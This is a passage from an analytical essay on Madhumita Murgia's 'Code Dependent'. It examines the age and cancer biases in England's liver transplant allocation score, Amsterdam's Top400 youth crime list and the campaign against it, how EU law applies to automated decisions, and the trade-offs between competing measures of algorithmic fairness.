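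The cap also makes the first number in the subtraction nearly the same for everyone. About 85% of patients are still alive five years after a transplant, so the expected time alive within the window is about 4.5 years for most groups. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the second number. Narayanan and colleagues argue that in practice the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant, although its designers had promoted it as a way to take survival after a transplant into account.

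That result has some merit. In the example, the 65-year-old will probably die within two years without a liver, while the 30-year-old can expect to live several more years and may receive a later one. Giving the first liver to the older patient could therefore save both, but only if the younger patient's score rises in time as the illness gets worse. Whether it does is the main point in dispute.

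### The evidence on younger patients

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most. Another 285 people in that age group had received livers by other routes.

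Trivedi's statement is too strong, since 133 younger patients did reach the top. But the reply doesn't show that the score treats younger people fairly. Judging that would require knowing how many of them were waiting, how ill they were and how many died, compared with older patients. The reply also shows that two thirds of the younger recipients got their livers by routes other than the score.

A BBC report, quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024), found that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. The longer waits alone might only mean that younger patients were less ill and could wait longer. Narayanan and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a 2024 study in The Lancet that confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

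Trivedi added that patients found the bias particularly unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older patients more often have it through habits such as drinking. The score doesn't account for blame, which would be hard to add because no committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking. But even someone who cares only about the number of years of life saved has reason to object to the cap on survival.

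### The cancer error and the 2022 revision

Patients with both chronic liver disease and liver cancer were also losing out. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, tested the score on simulated patients. They added liver cancer to the records of patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. The chance of an offer fell, because the model predicted that patients would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. The score subtracts this predicted survival, so a longer prediction lowers the score.

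The error affected patients with cancer, who rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years (excluding a suspension during the Covid pandemic). They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%).

The data are the probable cause. The designers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different sources, and the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and researchers saw the absurdity only when they ran the same patient through both. Publishing the 28 inputs had therefore not been enough to reveal it.

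*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), by surgeons and liver specialists in Leeds and London, defended the score. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors replied that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That is a medical reason for some cancer patients to wait, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical record should lengthen a patient's predicted life.

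The health service revised the score in 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. The new version kept the five-year cap.

### Whether the scheme saves lives

The main argument for the score is that fewer people die. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies confirmed that it saves more lives than the system it replaced, though they give no number. The same reader's comment cites Prasad and colleagues as saying that deaths on the waiting list fell. If so, a return to the old rules could lead to more deaths, and a journalist would find it harder to identify the people who would die than to find Sarah Meredith.

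However, the 2018 reform both introduced the score and let a liver go to a very ill patient anywhere in the country instead of staying in its region. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing, a better estimate of how urgently patients need a liver, or both. Comparing deaths before and after 2018 can't separate these effects. The comparison supports keeping the national scheme but not the cap, since the service could lengthen the window and still share livers nationally.

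The public may not object to the use of a computer as such. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 online survey in which most British participants supported using AI to allocate livers. They cared more about accuracy, consistency and impartiality than about being able to interpret the decision.

Narayanan and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the age bias. The health service could collect better data, which would allow predictions beyond five years. It could keep the current predictions but adjust the ranking so that younger patients receive an agreed share of livers. It could also remove age from the calculation. They like this option less but think it would be easier to defend to the public. The decision belongs to the Liver Advisory Group, a committee that meets every six months.

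## Murgia's case for due process and a human to appeal to

Sarah Meredith could not appeal against her transplant score, and her doctors could not override it. Murgia wants people in that position to have someone who must answer them. She explained why in several interviews when the book came out.

### From over-trust to harm

Murgia told Hendrix that people trust a computer's output too much, so nobody catches its statistical errors. The errors then multiply on a scale that one person's errors would not reach, and they mostly hurt people who were already vulnerable.

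Such systems undoubtedly make mistakes, but it is harder to show from Murgia's own cases that people trust them too much. Amsterdam's staff approved 125 ProKid+ listings that the managers later struggled to explain to parents. The staff may have deferred to the score, or they may have seen a place on the list as a form of help that needed little justification.

The claim that nobody catches the errors fits the English liver scheme better than it fits Amsterdam. The Dutch managers noticed a problem but left the 125 young people on the list. Someone who spots a mistake also has to be able and willing to undo it for the people already affected.

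Using a formula at scale can make errors worse, but it can also make them easier to fix. A prejudiced youth worker affects only the families he deals with, while a wrong weight in a formula affects everyone whose file contains that item. But the health service could correct the liver score's error about cancer for the whole country in one revision, which nobody can do with the prejudices of several hundred youth workers.

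Murgia told Esquire that the harms she found fell on "mostly marginalised groups". That is true of Salta, where the province surveyed only poor districts, and largely true of Amsterdam. But the liver score worked against younger patients and people with cancer, whatever their income. The case for a right of appeal applies to anyone, poor or not, who can't get a system's mistakes corrected.

### The ten questions

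*Code Dependent* ends with ten questions that Murgia thinks people should ask about any AI system. She took the idea from the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions for building a quantum computer, which she knew through her husband, a quantum physicist. Some concern fair wages for data labelers and payment for writers and musicians whose work companies use to train AI.

Some of Murgia's questions apply directly to risk scores. When a system helps decide who gets a benefit or bail, she asks who oversees the results and "who holds the pen", so that a person can appeal if something goes wrong. She also asks whether anyone who thinks the automated result is wrong should have a human alternative. In *How to Maintain Moral Authority Over AI Technology*, her short summary of the book, she adds that someone must be accountable for the harm these errors cause.

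Discussing couriers' pay on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), Murgia said she was not particular about what the rules looked like as long as there was some accountability. But she also told Hendrix that systems should not be used in areas where they can deeply affect a person until people know how to audit them. This goes further than a right of appeal, because it would have kept ProKid+ and the Salta platform from starting at all.

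De Balie, a debating centre in Amsterdam, invited her to discuss these questions in October 2025. According to its programme note, *Computer says criminal*, she thinks AI is often "ungovernable" and therefore dangerous. She had been milder on the Washington podcast, where she argued that governments can measure the harm a system does and enforce existing discrimination law, even if the technology changes quickly.

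### What an appeal could correct

Even with a hearing, a boy on the Top400 would have needed to know what was in his file and that a model had used it before he could challenge his place on the list, and the city had told staff not to mention the model. With that knowledge, for example, he might have shown that the police had recorded him as a suspect in a fight he only watched. He might also have argued that a bicycle theft at his address had nothing to do with him, or that two years of police attention was too much for one arrest.

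Neither he nor the official could prove whether he would ever commit a robbery, so a hearing can correct the records behind a prediction and its consequences more easily than the prediction itself. Some records would count against him even if they were accurate. The Dutch advisory council on criminal justice and youth protection warned in 2021 that people cannot change past facts such as their age at a first offence, so a tool that relies on them may rate a person badly forever. *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2025), the two organisations' submission to the Dutch data protection authority, cites this warning.

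Hearings would also have to be very accurate to correct a list made up mostly of false positives. In the invented city described earlier, the model flagged 140 future robbers and 980 harmless teenagers. If reviewers cleared half of the harmless teenagers and none of the future robbers, 630 names would remain, and 78% of them would still be harmless. If they cleared nine in ten of the harmless teenagers, 41% of the remaining names would be harmless. A city that sent police to the homes of those still on the list would have to justify the visits to the harmless teenagers its reviewers had missed.

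Sarah Meredith might have gained nothing from a hearing about her own file. The scheme could have had every fact about her right and still ranked her low, because the formula ignores any benefit after five years. She needed someone with the power to change the formula. One patient can seldom force such a change, so challenges to a rule usually come from organised groups, as they did in Amsterdam.

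### The campaign against the Top400

On 7 January 2020, PILP asked the city for its documents on the Top400, and it had to start court proceedings before it received them all. Fieke Jansen's report on the documents came out in November 2022, the day after the premiere of *Mothers*, a documentary by Nirit Peled about families affected by the list. By then, most of the young people selected with ProKid+ had probably been off the list for about four years.

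Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group in the coalition behind the campaign, wrote in EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) that the mayor kept defending the programme, so the coalition looked into suing. A lawyer's analysis found possible breaches of data protection law, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the right to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

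Former members of the Top400 had the best claim to a remedy but were reluctant to seek one in public. Many were adults by then and wanted to leave it behind, and some feared further harm if they became visible. Several agreed to join an advisory group, which met before each step. Bits of Freedom prepared to bring the case in its own name, with PILP's lawyers representing it.

The coalition made four demands of the city:

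- end covert observation by "street coaches", who work with young people in public places
- stop the compulsory and broad exchange of information between the programme's directors and schools
- pay compensation to the people selected by the algorithm
- acknowledge publicly that selecting them this way was unethical

The city agreed to stop the covert observation and to limit what it shared with schools. It said its practice already differed from the documents PILP had obtained, and it offered to write new ones. A settlement seemed close, and the officials needed only the mayor's approval, but she refused because she thought the city had done nothing unlawful.

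By then the city's concessions had weakened the lawsuit. The city had changed two of the disputed practices and had used the algorithm only temporarily, so a judge might find too little left to rule on. The coalition also feared that a defeat would legitimise similar lists elsewhere, and it dropped the case. The changes gave some protection to young people added to the list later, but the 125 whom the city had chosen with ProKid+ received neither compensation nor an acknowledgement.

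This is one side's account, and it is too harsh in at least one place. Bits of Freedom wrote that nobody had properly evaluated the programme from the viewpoint of the people affected. But the office that runs the lists had commissioned a study of the experiences of people on the Top600 and Top400, *In gesprek met* (Hofstra and Buysse, 2023). The campaigners may not count a study ordered by the programme's own managers as a proper evaluation, but the city did seek the views of people on the lists.

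The Top400 itself stopped at the end of 2025. Bits of Freedom's *Our highlights* (2025) presented this as the result of years of pressure. But the neighbouring town of Amstelveen, which takes part in the Top600, wrote in a letter, *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), that the direct reason for the change was the justice ministry's study of the Top600. Both could have played a part, although the campaign doesn't explain why the city replaced the Top600 at the same time.

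From 2026 a single method replaces the Top600, Safe Alternative (the renamed Top400) and a third scheme. Police, boroughs and other partners can nominate people, and these organisations decide together whether each person needs the programme. Parents and people who have been on the lists sit on an advisory panel, and a supervisory committee is to examine how well the method protects people's rights.

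These changes go some way towards Murgia's remedies, but the letter describes no hearing or appeal for people who object to being listed. The supervisory committee was also late. Amsterdam had promised its council such a committee for Safe Alternative in 2024, but postponed the committee's review until after the new method had begun. By then, the list it was meant to examine would no longer exist.

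### Whether European law would have reached ProKid+

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions, but where the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, people can still ask for a human to intervene, and they can give their own view and contest the decision. This is close to what Murgia asks for. A separate directive limits automated decisions by the police. Both laws took effect in May 2018, almost two years after the ProKid+ trial, so they would mainly affect any attempt to repeat it.

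The difficulty is the word "solely", because Amsterdam's staff checked each case. A human check counts only if it is more than a token gesture. In a 2023 case about Uber, Amsterdam's appeal court considered, among other things, how much time staff spent gathering and weighing information about the individual. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that computing a risk score can itself be an automated decision if the decision that follows depends mainly on the score.

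That ruling would help the 125, since the city would not have considered them by this route without their scores. The city could reply that it also required an arrest and weighed whether each listing was proportionate. A court would want to know how long staff spent on each name and how many they rejected. If staff approved nearly every name within minutes, the decision depended mainly on the score.

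The EU's AI Act addresses crime prediction more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective facts directly linked to that crime. This exception does not fit ProKid+ well, because the model predicted offences that had not yet happened.

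The city could still have argued that the arrest requirement and the manual check meant the assessment did not rest "solely" on profiling. It could also have disputed that a logistic regression is an AI system in the legal sense. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom note that it is still unclear whether the Act covers profiles based on fixed rules, and there could be a similar dispute over a simple formula.

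The two organisations want the data protection authority to apply the SCHUFA reasoning to the ban, so that a prediction would be illegal if an official's decision depended mainly on it. They also warn that automation bias can make human involvement worthless as a safeguard. This is a campaigners' argument, and the SCHUFA ruling concerned the GDPR rather than the AI Act. On a narrow reading, the ban would cover a model that put names on a list by itself but not the 2016 trial.

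Neither rule would have helped most of the Top400, because people wrote and applied the criteria that put them on the list. A boy listed for an arrest, truancy and three changes of primary school could get the same police visits as one listed for his score. For him, the coalition's lawyers had to rely on broader privacy and children's rights. If the purpose is to protect people from being treated as future criminals without a hearing, it makes little sense for the protection to depend on how much of the selection a computer did.

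### Objections to the book

Oldfield complains that Murgia never defines "algorithm", although the book depends on the word, and that her description of machine-learning models is incorrect. This looseness leads her to write, in her summary of the book, that an algorithm curated the list on which Diana Sardjoe found her sons, although ProKid+ may have selected neither of them. She also repeats as fact the governor's unproven claim that the Salta model was 86% accurate.

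Oldfield also criticizes the book for "cherry-picked research and stories". Murgia replies, in effect, that she began with no view about whose stories she would tell and only later noticed how many came from people on the margins. That may well be true, but cases found this way can't show how often such systems do harm.

The case for a right of appeal doesn't depend on how often the systems are wrong. Courts let convicted people appeal without first establishing how many convictions are wrong. The objection has more force against Murgia's wish to keep systems out of serious decisions until people can audit them. Judging that proposal requires considering the people a system helps, including patients who are alive because of the national liver scheme, and a selection of harmful cases leaves them out.

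Oldfield's best question is why an algorithm hiring and firing workers is different from a human doing the same thing, and she finds no real discussion of it in the book. Murgia's argument contains a partial answer. People defer to a computer more than they would to a colleague, and one formula repeats the same mistake in every case, so a person can't hope that a different official will be fairer. On the Washington AI Network podcast, Murgia called the software that manages couriers a faceless boss whose door they can't knock on to say that something is unfair.

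These are differences of degree, since a clerk who applies a rigid checklist can be just as hard to argue with. Amsterdam's checklist had many of the faults that Murgia finds in software. Her argument is stronger if it covers any decision that nobody will explain or reconsider, and treats software as an easy way to make many of them.

### Whether better design would be enough

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system. In 2021 it began work on a model to detect welfare fraud, hoping to show that a city could use AI ethically and effectively. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) introduces an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city revised the model after tests showed it was biased. Some biases remained in a real-world pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped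 the model.

The project suggests that good intentions and careful design are not enough. But it also shows that a city can catch errors if it looks for them. Officials tested the model for bias, tried it on a limited scale and dropped it when the results were poor. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible, though there is a mathematical reason why revising a model for fairness is difficult.

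In this invented example, a model checks welfare applications from two groups. In each group, it flags half of the irregular applications and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irregular | 200 | 100 |
| Irregular and flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Honest but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 44% | 64% |

An honest applicant has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but a flag is much less reliable in group B because irregular applications are rarer there. The city could make flags equally reliable by reducing the number of honest applicants flagged in group B from 90 to 40, but an honest applicant would then have a 10% chance of being investigated in group A and a 4.4% chance in group B. When irregular applications are more common in one group than in the other, no imperfect model that catches some of them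 can equalise both the reliability of its flags and its error rates.

Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more and defend that choice to the group it disadvantages. An applicant can't discover the imbalance from her own case, because she sees only that an investigator has come to her door. People can object to the choice only if officials count the flags and mistakes in each group, as Amsterdam did, and publish the results.
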